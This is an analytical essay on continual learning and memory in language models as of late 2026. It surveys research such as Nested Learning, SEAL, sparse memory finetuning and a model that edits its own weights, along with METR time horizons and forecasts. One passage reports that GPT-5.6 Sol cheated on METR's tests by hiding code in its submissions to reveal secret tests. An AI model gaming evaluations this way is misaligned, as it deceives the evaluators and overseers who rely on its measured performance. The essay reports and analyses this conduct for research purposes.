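### Parts that learn at different speeds

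Titans has fixed weights and one quickly changing memory, with nothing in between. Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap in *Nested Learning* with what they call a continuum memory system. It replaces a transformer's feedforward network with several blocks that update at different rates. In a simple form, block *l* collects gradients over $C_l$ tokens and then takes one step:

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l - \eta_l \sum_{i = t - C_l + 1}^{t} \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_l; x_i) \quad \text{whenever } t \text{ is a multiple of } C_l$$

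An assistant that takes in 80,000 tokens a day might have three blocks that update every 16, every 1,000 and every million tokens. The fast block would update 5,000 times a day, the middle one 80 times, and the slow one about once every 12 days. The fast block would store Hartley's preference almost at once but might lose it by the afternoon. The slow block would keep only what noticeably affected the total accumulated over many days.

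This should reduce forgetting for much the same reason as replay. An update based on a million tokens reflects hundreds of clients, so it is less likely to correct one client's entry at the expense of another's. If the fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it, and Behrouz and colleagues argue that the system can then partly recover the lost knowledge. But a fact mentioned only once may never have much effect on the slow blocks. People can remember a single important remark for years. To do the same, a system like this would need some way to mark the remark as worth keeping.

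Hope, their proof of concept, combines these blocks with a module based on Titans that learns its own update rule. Behrouz and colleagues tested it on several kinds of continual learning, such as learning a new language, learning to recognise new categories over time and answering questions about a new collection of documents, and they describe the results as promising. They want to end the division between training and use, but a benchmark in which a model studies some material and then answers questions is much shorter and tidier than months of work. Developers can start the blocks from the feedforward weights of an existing model and continue training from there, instead of training them from scratch.

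### Teaching new facts to a finished model

Another approach keeps an existing model's design and lets the model write its own study material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a version of this approach called SEAL. Given a passage, the model writes a list of things that follow from it, and ordinary training on that list changes the model's weights. From the accountant's instruction, it might write "Hartley can't use software that blocks custom subject lines". The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to better answers, so the model learns to write lists that are better to train on.

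On questions about short encyclopaedia passages, this raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, presumably because the reward favoured whatever helped this model learn. Writing out a fact's consequences also seems a sensible way to make the fact usable. The models that learned about the invented metal Zorvathine likewise needed varied examples before they could apply what they knew.

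A second experiment tested a skill, solving visual puzzles from a few examples. The model had only a billion weights, and it chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. Its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% before it. Without changing its weights, the model solved none of the puzzles. But the test covered just eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training. Each change to the weights served a single puzzle, so the experiment did not show a skill building up over time.

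SEAL's reward depends only on how well the model answers questions about the latest passage, so a list that taught that passage perfectly would earn the reward even if it ruined the model's knowledge of earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) reports that successive edits can overwrite what the model learned earlier. It adds a gate that measures how each edit affects older knowledge and rejects the edit or scales it down if the damage is too great. Rejecting an edit protects older knowledge, but it also prevents the model from learning the new material.

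To reduce the overlap, Lin and colleagues took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its feedforward networks with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold a key and a value. The model reads only 128 slots for each token. To teach it something new, they updated only the values in a few hundred slots.

The difficulty is choosing the slots. Some of those that a sentence about Hartley reads from will be useful for English grammar in general, and changing them would affect everything. So Lin and colleagues borrow a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. The score of slot *i* is

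$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

where *c*(*i*) counts how often the new material reads from the slot, *B* is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 batches gets a logarithm of zero, so it never changes. If it appears in nine, the logarithm is 4.6, and if it appears in none, 6.9.

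They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and measured forgetting by its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Updating all the weights cut that score by 89%, training only a small LoRA adapter cut it by 71%, and the sparse method cut it by 11%. The sparse method also learned at least as much as the other two, and its score on the new facts kept rising throughout training, which suggests that later facts didn't wipe out earlier ones. Part of its advantage came from a different training algorithm, but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

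This is probably the best evidence that a language model can take in facts one at a time without badly damaging its other abilities. The method worked in a model designed around memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports similar results after adding such layers to models that had already been trained. Full training taught these models little and badly damaged their performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

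Still, 1,000 facts isn't many. The method changed up to 500 slots per fact, so if every fact needed its own slots, a million slots would run out after 2,000 facts. After that, new facts would have to share slots with old ones, and some of the interference would return. The tests also used direct questions about the facts, so they don't show whether the model would recall one unprompted.

### A model that edited itself

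In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues let Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit itself. The model received its marked answers to practice maths problems. It could read its weights, write new values with Python code, and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. The software blocked all ordinary training. Before submitting an edit, the model received its results on reserved practice problems and could withdraw the edit.

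The model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it hit the 16,384-token limit. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The gain looks real. Fan and colleagues chose the problems and the statistical test in advance, tested the original and edited models on the same problems with the same random seeds, and collected eight answers to each problem. The 95% interval for the gain is 5.0 to 8.1 points. To help show where the gain came from, the last column gives accuracy among finished answers only. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so this is the overall accuracy divided by the share of finished answers.

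| Model | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The edited models finished more often, but they were no more likely to be right when they did. Finishing more often is useful, but a higher token limit might have achieved some of that improvement, and Fan and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also don't compare the model's edits with arbitrary ones of a similar kind, which would show how much the model's reasoning contributed. They tested the edits only on maths, so the edits may have made the model worse at tasks where long deliberation helps.

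The session 8 edit was the most successful, but it can't have stored any particular memory, because it only added 0.5 to one kind of bias in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. These layers keep a compressed running record of the text, which serves as short-term memory. By the model's own account, the edit made that record fade faster, so the model's reasoning got stuck less often.

Fan and colleagues also write that the model "only gets better" over eight sessions, but each session began with the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. In five sessions, the model withdrew or found nothing worth submitting. The other three produced gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, but three independent results will rise in order by chance one time in six. The average gain across all eight sessions was 1.4 points.

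The experiment does show that a model can diagnose a fault in its own behaviour and make a lasting correction without gradient descent. In a separate test, the researchers overwrote part of one matrix in a copy of the model, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The model traced the fault to the right matrix and restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. This kind of self-repair could become useful alongside a memory. But a model that can find one broken matrix may still be unable to identify which of its billions of weights should hold Hartley's invoice format.

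### What personal weights would cost

Even if a model could reliably store memories in its weights, serving a separate model to each user would be expensive. The hardware has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and providers save a great deal of money by reading them once for many users at the same time. If the weights take *P* bytes, producing one token for each of *m* users requires reading *P* bytes when they share a model and *mP* bytes when each has a separate one. The weights of Llama 3 70B take 140 GB, so with 100 users the hardware would have to read 14,000 GB instead of 140 GB.

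Adapters make this total much smaller, to *P* + *mA*, because users can share the main weights and keep only a small addition of *A* bytes each. A typical LoRA adapter for Llama 3 70B stores each change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices, 16 numbers wide. Applied throughout the model, it has about 207 million weights and takes 0.41 GB. For 100 users, the hardware would read 181 GB, or 30% more than without personal weights. The objection that a personalised model prevents shared serving is therefore decisive against separate full models but much weaker against adapters, which are also small enough to move between machines.

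LoRA lost 71% in the sparse-memory experiment. A provider can always remove an adapter to recover the original model, but the forgetting persists while the adapter is attached. Personal memory slots might be a better choice. In Lin and colleagues' model, 500 slots of 1,024 numbers take about 1 MB, so 200 clients' preferences would need at most 200 MB. That is manageable, although a text file could hold each preference in under 100 bytes.

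Testing may be the larger burden. When the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 edited itself in the same experiment, it submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. A test would catch that immediately, but small losses are harder to detect. Fan and colleagues' check before each submission used 256 problems with two answers each, and the measured change had a standard error of about 1.2 points. A loss of 0.2 points would be too small for this check to detect reliably, yet repeated every working day for six months it would add up to 25 points. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous day's would eventually reveal the decline, but by then undoing it could mean discarding weeks of memories.

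That check allowed up to 4,096 tokens per answer, or up to about 2.1 million tokens in total for the edited model. This is 26 times the 80,000 tokens in an office worker's day, and the check covered only mathematics. A provider would also want to test whether the updated assistant still refused dangerous requests and kept other clients' details confidential. Running all these tests every night for every user would cost far more than the assistant's work itself. Testing is affordable when one update serves everybody, which helps explain why companies whose models learn from use have mostly pooled their users' data.

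### Products at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have released a general assistant that learns from one person's conversations by changing its weights. In November, Fan and colleagues still described the normal life of a language model as "trained once, frozen and deployed". The closest examples are Cursor's coding model, which learns from all its users together, and the open models that Trajectory retrains for individual customers.

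The most widely used assistants still store memories as text. Meta hasn't explained how its Active Memory works, so outsiders can't completely rule out that it changes the model's weights. But the launch announcement doesn't mention weight updates for individual users, and it very likely would have if Meta had made them work in a mass-market assistant.

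## What else could be the main obstacle?

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep each user's memories as text, so models may go without lasting personal memories in their weights for some time. How much this holds them back depends on what other limits they have and how those limits combine.

Suppose an AI assistant scores 20 out of 100 for memory (*M*), 40 for avoiding careless errors (*E*) and 80 for reasoning (*R*). In one office it answers unrelated questions, and its capability is a weighted sum, $C = 0.1M + 0.6E + 0.3R$. In another office every job needs all three abilities, so its capability equals its lowest score, $C = \min(M, E, R)$. The table shows how *C* changes in each office when one ability is raised to 100 and the other two stay the same.

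| Change | Capability when abilities add up | Capability when the weakest decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 |
| Perfect memory | 58 | 40 |
| No careless errors | 86 | 20 |
| Perfect reasoning | 56 | 20 |

Memory has the lowest score in both offices. In the first, though, eliminating careless errors would help far more than perfecting memory. In the second, memory is what limits the total, but perfecting it only raises the total to 40, because careless errors then become the limit.

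The weakest link also depends on what a job requires. If a job needs a memory score of only 10 but an error score of 80, the assistant has twice the memory score it needs but only half the error score. Two limits can also tie. If both scores were 20, fixing only one would gain nothing in the second office, so neither would count as the binding constraint, although fixing both would help a lot. Something similar happened in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a complete log did little for GPT-5.5 until the model also had tools to search and process it.

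Most work probably falls between the two offices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI agents, says that a failure at any step of research can constrain the whole process. Suppose a project has six steps of one day each, and agents make five of them ten times faster. The project then takes 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5 days instead of 6, and the unchanged step takes up two-thirds of that time. Better memory would matter most if agents fail at that step because they lack memory.

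### Learning from few examples

Patel, who made the best-known case for learning on the job, has also described a different weakness, poor sample efficiency. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2026 essay, he estimates that models in training need about a million times as many examples as a person to learn the same thing.

Companies make up for this with repetition. In reinforcement learning, a thousand copies of a coding agent can attempt the same change to identical copies of a software project. Patel calls a task "grindable" if a program can check the result and the agents can start again from exactly the same point. Buying something online is easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. Companies can build imitation websites for practice, which takes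 a lot of labour now but should get easier as coding agents improve.

Nobody can build a faithful imitation of an election or a court case. A standard statistical formula gives an idea of how much that matters. Suppose a new kind of argument raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from wins and losses alone, at the usual 5% significance level, the lawyer would need about

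$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

cases with the argument and as many without it. A simulator could run that many attempts quickly, but few lawyers will ever argue so many comparable cases. They learn anyway because they get more from a case than its result. A lawyer might notice, for example, that the judge lost patience during one witness's testimony.

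Better memory would help an agent accumulate the few cases it sees, but the agent would still have to work out what they show. The sales-forecasting agents that changed their minds about a bed frame after a tiny change in score remembered the score correctly but read too much into the change.

On the other hand, models learn much more efficiently from their context than from training. Astra, for example, quickly grasped the ARC-AGI-3 games in context. Similarly, small models needed many training examples to absorb a fact about the invented metal Zorvathine but could pick it up at once from a prompt. If a system could keep what it learns in context, the inefficiency of training would matter much less. This favours notes or a saved context over ordinary weight updates, which would reintroduce that inefficiency.

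Tom Reed thinks the obstacle is a shortage of data. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (May 2026), he argues that AI companies lack the data a model would need to practise most things, and that in most cases no such data exists. Even a more efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He also doubts that simulations could replace it, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. If Reed is right, learning during use becomes more important, because that is when a system would encounter the missing data. However, it still couldn't learn from the outcome of a long task, such as a year-long lawsuit, until the task ended.

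A related view is that training on checkable tasks won't generalise far beyond them. *A Bear Case*, an essay from before GPT-5's release, predicts this for reinforcement learning. METR's latest tests, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), give it some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

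Knowing what METR's staff had tried before might have helped with the evaluations. But scoring a philosophical argument doesn't require knowledge of a particular workplace or memory of last week's work, so forgetting probably doesn't explain that result. People may have developed their judgement through years of practice, but a company could in principle give a model that practice before release.

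### Learning without a teacher

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) agree in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn essentially nothing, but they think a lasting memory is only part of what is missing. Engineers now collect the data, choose the training method and check the results, whereas children do all of this themselves.

Their proposed design combines two kinds of learning. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they learn the sounds of their own language. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they learn to walk. Observation gives the system a model of the world to plan with, and action gives it more useful things to observe. A third component, System M, monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to control what the other two attend to, when they learn and when to replay past experience from an episodic memory.

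Suppose clients keep sending back the accountant's invoices. To learn from this without help, her assistant would have to notice that something was wrong, decide whether to read old emails or try a different format, and save what it found. A better memory would make the last step easier and give the assistant more to look through, but the assistant would still have to decide what to do. Dupoux and colleagues list three abilities that current systems lack: choosing their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing.

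They propose to build such a system through a process modelled on evolution, which looks for the best starting design φ:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0, \ldots, A_K, B_0, \ldots, B_K), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

The design φ determines the controller *M* and the initial states of the two learning systems, $A_0$ and $B_0$. During one simulated lifetime, *A* and *B* learn from an environment, Env, while *M* stays fixed. The function $\mathcal{L}$ then scores the whole lifetime, so each lifetime gives the outer search over φ only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of simulated lifetimes, and they think fully autonomous learning systems with a broad scope are probably decades away.

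Their argument relies mostly on comparisons with animals and children. They offer the design as a blueprint and don't test whether adding such a controller improves a system. Current agents also seem to have some of the abilities they are said to lack, at least in limited settings. For instance, the Qwen model that edited its own weights could test its edits and undo them.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest a test that counts how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that test, and six months later Astra did very well on it without the kind of separate controller they describe. However, the games give immediate feedback, which makes it much easier for a system to track how well it is doing. Dupoux and colleagues also suggest comparing how many hours of exposure people and machines need to learn a language. Children would still win that comparison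 easily, since language models train on far more words than any child could hear.

### Careless errors and computer screens

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton group that evaluates AI agents, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that real-world use depends on factors beyond capability. Reliability is an obvious candidate for the main obstacle, because an assistant that handles most invoices correctly may still need someone to check all of them.

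Memory would fix only some errors. Suppose an agent fails at 10 tasks in 100, and 6 of those failures come from forgetting something the user had told it. Perfect memory would raise its success rate from 90% to 96%. If failures are independent, its chance of completing a job of ten such tasks without error would rise from 35% to 66%. This is a large improvement, but the agent would still fail about a third of such jobs for reasons unrelated to memory. Testers would have to sort failures by cause to know how realistic these proportions are, and published results rarely include that breakdown.

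Computer use poses several problems at once. Patel points out that video fills the context window quickly, so a larger working space would help an agent follow what happens on a screen. Persistent memory would help it remember where to find a particular menu in a firm's accounting software. Neither would help an agent that misreads a number on the screen.

Patel's complaint about slow progress may also be going out of date. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer tasks with a human baseline of 72.4%. But the model still failed a quarter of the tasks, and a benchmark can't include the peculiarities of every company's software.

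### What models have achieved with frozen weights

If the lack of lasting memory were holding back every kind of work, models with frozen weights shouldn't have improved very much. METR's measurements show that they have. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

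Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures of 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's assessment that Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least" 16 hours. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years.

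The most recent figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, so the tests couldn't measure how far beyond 16 hours Mythos Preview could go.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated so often. METR (2026) found, for example, that it had concealed code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Estimates of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considers none of them reliable.

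The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend.

All these models kept the same weights while they worked, and companies improved the results mainly by training new models. This is strong evidence against the idea that progress must stall until models can update themselves.

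Frozen models can also be very valuable. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites METR's estimate that perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress is due to AI. That estimate relies on unpublished data, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending explains much of the acceleration.

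METR's results are much weaker evidence against Patel's claim that models can't do whole jobs because, as Herd pointed out, the tasks may need little memory. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay on METR's measure, compares a one-month task to a new employee's first project. A system could have a one-month horizon and still be no better at its tenth project than at its first.

### Why the results from real research are worse

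The figures from inside AI companies are less impressive. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, over half of the 4–8 hour tasks its agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* used the same report to estimate that OpenAI's agents could complete tasks of only about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time. July's results were similar to the average since January. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. METR had estimated a task length of about three hours for Mythos Preview at the same 80% success rate.

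OpenAI's next report, the November *Research acceleration* (2026) update, seems to contradict the idea that reliability is flat. It found that success without help roughly doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. Yet Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found only slow growth in the 80% horizon from June to October. He put it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google.

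Both findings can be true. METR's formula has two unknowns, *h* and β, so OpenAI's two success rates for each month are enough to estimate them if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
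| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon more than doubles, while the 80% horizon hardly moves. Agents got much better at long tasks, but they may have kept failing at a fair number of short ones. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points per month and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved.

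An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of requests were too vague to fulfil or relied on broken tools, no agent could complete more than 80% of requests, however short. Naam tries to correct for this, but the right correction is hard to know. Better memory might help with some vague requests, because an assistant that remembers a researcher's last experiment is more likely to know what "run it again with the new data" means.

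### Does missing context explain the gap?

Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work may come from differences in the expertise of the people used to estimate task lengths. METR bases its task lengths on people with general programming skill. Naam notes that an expert in the field can often do the same task much faster, perhaps ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on a researcher who knows the work well, a ten-hour task on METR's scale could count as a one-hour task at OpenAI.

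Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI. A tenfold difference in how fast people work would leave a factor of about three unexplained. It would also give some support to Patel's claim that much of people's value at work comes from accumulated context, although some of an expert's advantage comes from training before the job.

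The kinds of work that agents do well don't fit a simple story about missing context.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
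| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Answering a technical question about OpenAI's systems often requires knowledge that a new employee wouldn't have, yet agents do it fairly well. OpenAI says that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and that attendance has fallen this year. Agents can evidently find a lot of company-specific knowledge in code, logs and documents. They do much worse at writing the code that runs and serves models, even though they can read the existing code. The tasks also differ in length and difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

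The researchers' complaints also go beyond forgetting. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents struggle with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain serious mistakes. A lasting record of corrections might reduce some of these problems, particularly if researchers keep having to correct the same mistakes.

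A more direct test would examine what people say when they intervene. If a researcher repeats something an agent learned in an earlier session, persistent memory could have prevented the interruption. If she supplies a fact that nobody had written down or told the agent, the agent would have needed access to that fact before memory could help. If she points out a bug or a badly designed experiment, the cause may be poor reasoning or judgement. Testers could then restart the failed tasks, adding only the missing facts, and count how many the agents complete.

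A larger experiment could give the same real tasks to people new to a project, people who have worked on it for months, and agents with and without its full record. If familiarity makes people much more successful but the record does little for the agents, the agents would be missing something the record doesn't supply, such as practice or the ability to use what they read. If the record helps the agents about as much as familiarity helps people, missing context would explain much of the gap. OpenAI uses an agent to classify its research sessions as successes or failures, so it could probably start by using that agent to classify the interventions too.

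## What have forecasters predicted about memory, and what has happened since?

Without experiments like these, forecasters have had to guess how long the memory limit will last. Several have put dates on their guesses, so it is possible to check them. *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026), an informal survey of AI safety researchers, also collects public forecasts, and most of the quotations in the table come from there. Kokotajlo and Alexander, in *AI 2027*, tell a month-by-month story, first published in April 2025, in which AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. The 40% figure comes from a prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*

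| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Probability | What would count | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Recurrent memory becomes worth using by April 2027 | None given for this step | A leading model that thinks and keeps memories in vectors | Not due; no public sign of it |
| June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | "AI learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | 50% by 2032 | After six months, an AI video editor knows the job as deeply as a person would | Not due, not met |
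| June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The same milestone | 50% by the end of 2028 | The same | Not due, not met |
| August 2025 | Nathan Lambert | Within 18 months, memory features will "start to appear magical" | None | Users' impressions | Due in February 2027 |
| October 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | No full AGI score within a year | "Unlikely" to be reached | 100 points on their ten abilities | Correct |
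| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues" | None | Agents that learn continually, use computers well and are more intelligent | Too early to judge |
| October 2025 | Prediction market | A major conceptual breakthrough before 2027 | 40% | A working general model, not just a paper | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | AI companies release something in 2026 "which they call continual learning" | "Probably" | A product with that name | Apparently not, among the leading companies |
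| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas | In 2026, "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" | "Probably" | Not defined | Depends on the definition |
| February 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Skills and context will be "plenty good enough", and this will be "clear within the year" | None | Not defined | Plausible for coding, not clear elsewhere |

Hendrycks and colleagues were right, but their prediction was an easy one. On their scale, a frozen model without notes can't get above 90.

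The market's wording is odder because a model with frozen weights could qualify by holding up better than its contemporaries over long contexts. GPT-6 Astra arguably did so on OpenAI's long-context search test. But the advance must also be conceptual, not just the result of scaling, and we can't judge that without knowing how OpenAI achieved it.

Patel's prediction about 2026 was more accurate about what companies would release than about what they would call it. The leading companies introduced notes, searchable histories and Meta's "Active Memory", while the startup Trajectory built its product around the term "continual learning", according to Inc. Russia. In June 2025, Patel also expected a "broken early version" to appear well before anything that learns like a person. Note-taking agents that keep outdated lessons fit that description quite well.

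Patel's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028 are median forecasts for the same milestone, and the 18 months since June 2025 are only weak evidence for one over the other. If the chance of reaching the milestone were the same every year, Patel's median of seven years would imply an 86% chance of not reaching it by December 2026, and Kokotajlo's median of three and a half years would imply 74%. The lack of success so far therefore favours Patel's forecast by only 1.16 to 1. The real ratio is probably even closer to 1, because Kokotajlo expects most of the progress to come late.

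Other prominent researchers have made statements that are harder to score. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that a list of problems, including continual learning, would take a decade to solve. Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. Both estimates could be true if each paper takes a few years. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If that is the underlying problem, a model could store everything that happened at work and still learn too little from it.

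Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has listed several breakthroughs he thinks AGI still needs. In a forum discussion titled *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a critic argues that his timeline leaves too little time to make them and suggests forecasting each missing ability separately.

In the survey, five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years, and three of them gave less than 30%. But the answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. One respondent who said 40% would have said about 65% if the question had counted working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. That 25-point difference shows how much a forecast can depend on what "solved" means, though the survey was small and its organisers call it low-effort.

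### Did anyone solve continual learning in 2026?

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest of these predictions, though he qualified it with a "probably" that Transformer's account omits. Whether he was right depends on which of three things he meant.

If he meant useful notes that carry over between sessions, he was mostly right, at least about software. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described asking Claude Opus 4.6 to start a complex project. It looked through his older projects and found, for example, that one dataset had needed a preparation step that wasn't obvious before a tool could use it. Ball saw no reason not to call this a kind of learning on the job. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that notes and long contexts would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". It also reported that Claude could ignore an irrelevant note about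 an apple, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

The evidence from outside software is less favourable. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the models businesses use still don't learn continuously, so employees have to guide them repeatedly, like new recruits. The article profiles a company that sells a remedy and so has a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, one of the company's founders, Mark Girolami, blames the way companies design and deploy AI systems more than any basic flaw in the models. In the same month, Mowshowitz passed on a tip that people setting up agents should imagine they "just woke up with zero memory" and ask what they would need.

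Douglas was partly right if "solved" means measured improvement from one task to the next. Agents improved somewhat with experience on Continual Learning Bench, and by October practice was helping the leading models at Epoch AI's board game, though revised prompts may explain part of that gain. But the models learned more slowly than most employers would accept from a person.

If he meant weights that learn safely from use, he was wrong, unless such a system appears in the last weeks of the year. The closest deployed systems, from Cursor and Trajectory, retrain models under their developers' or customers' control. Fan and colleagues, whose model edited its own weights, want a person to approve every model produced this way, according to The Rio Times. Researchers at Georgia Tech improved an already trained model's answers about new events by 14 percentage points over existing methods, but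 Inc. Russia reports that they haven't tested their system for continuous updating.

Safety would remain a problem even if such a system worked. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in *Transformer*, warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" once a model keeps learning after release. Stephanie Chan said in her 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. A company that had solved continual learning might therefore have good reasons to keep its model's weights frozen.

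### Recurrent memory in *AI 2027*

The story in *AI 2027* depends on a kind of memory that it calls neuralese. In an ordinary transformer, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. To send a conclusion back to the lower layers for further processing, the model has to write it as a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

A recurrent model would instead feed the vector from a high layer back into a low one. In Llama 3 70B, that vector has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, nearly 8,000 times as many as a token carries. Not all of that capacity would be useful, and *AI 2027* gives a more cautious figure of potentially over 1,000 times.

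The scenario also has agents keep their long-term memories as bundles of vectors instead of text. In the passage, which the essay *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces, some of these stores would serve a single task, and others would be shared by all the agents working for a person or company, or on a type of job. An assistant with such a memory might keep impressions that are hard to put into words, but its user couldn't read them to check for mistakes.

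Kokotajlo and his co-authors believed that no leading company had adopted the idea, and they guessed that this was because it made training inefficient. In ordinary training, the text is known in advance, so a model can learn to predict all its tokens at once. With recurrence, each step needs a vector from the step before, so the model has to process the text one token at a time. They forecast that by April 2027, researchers would have made training with recurrence more efficient and increased its benefits.

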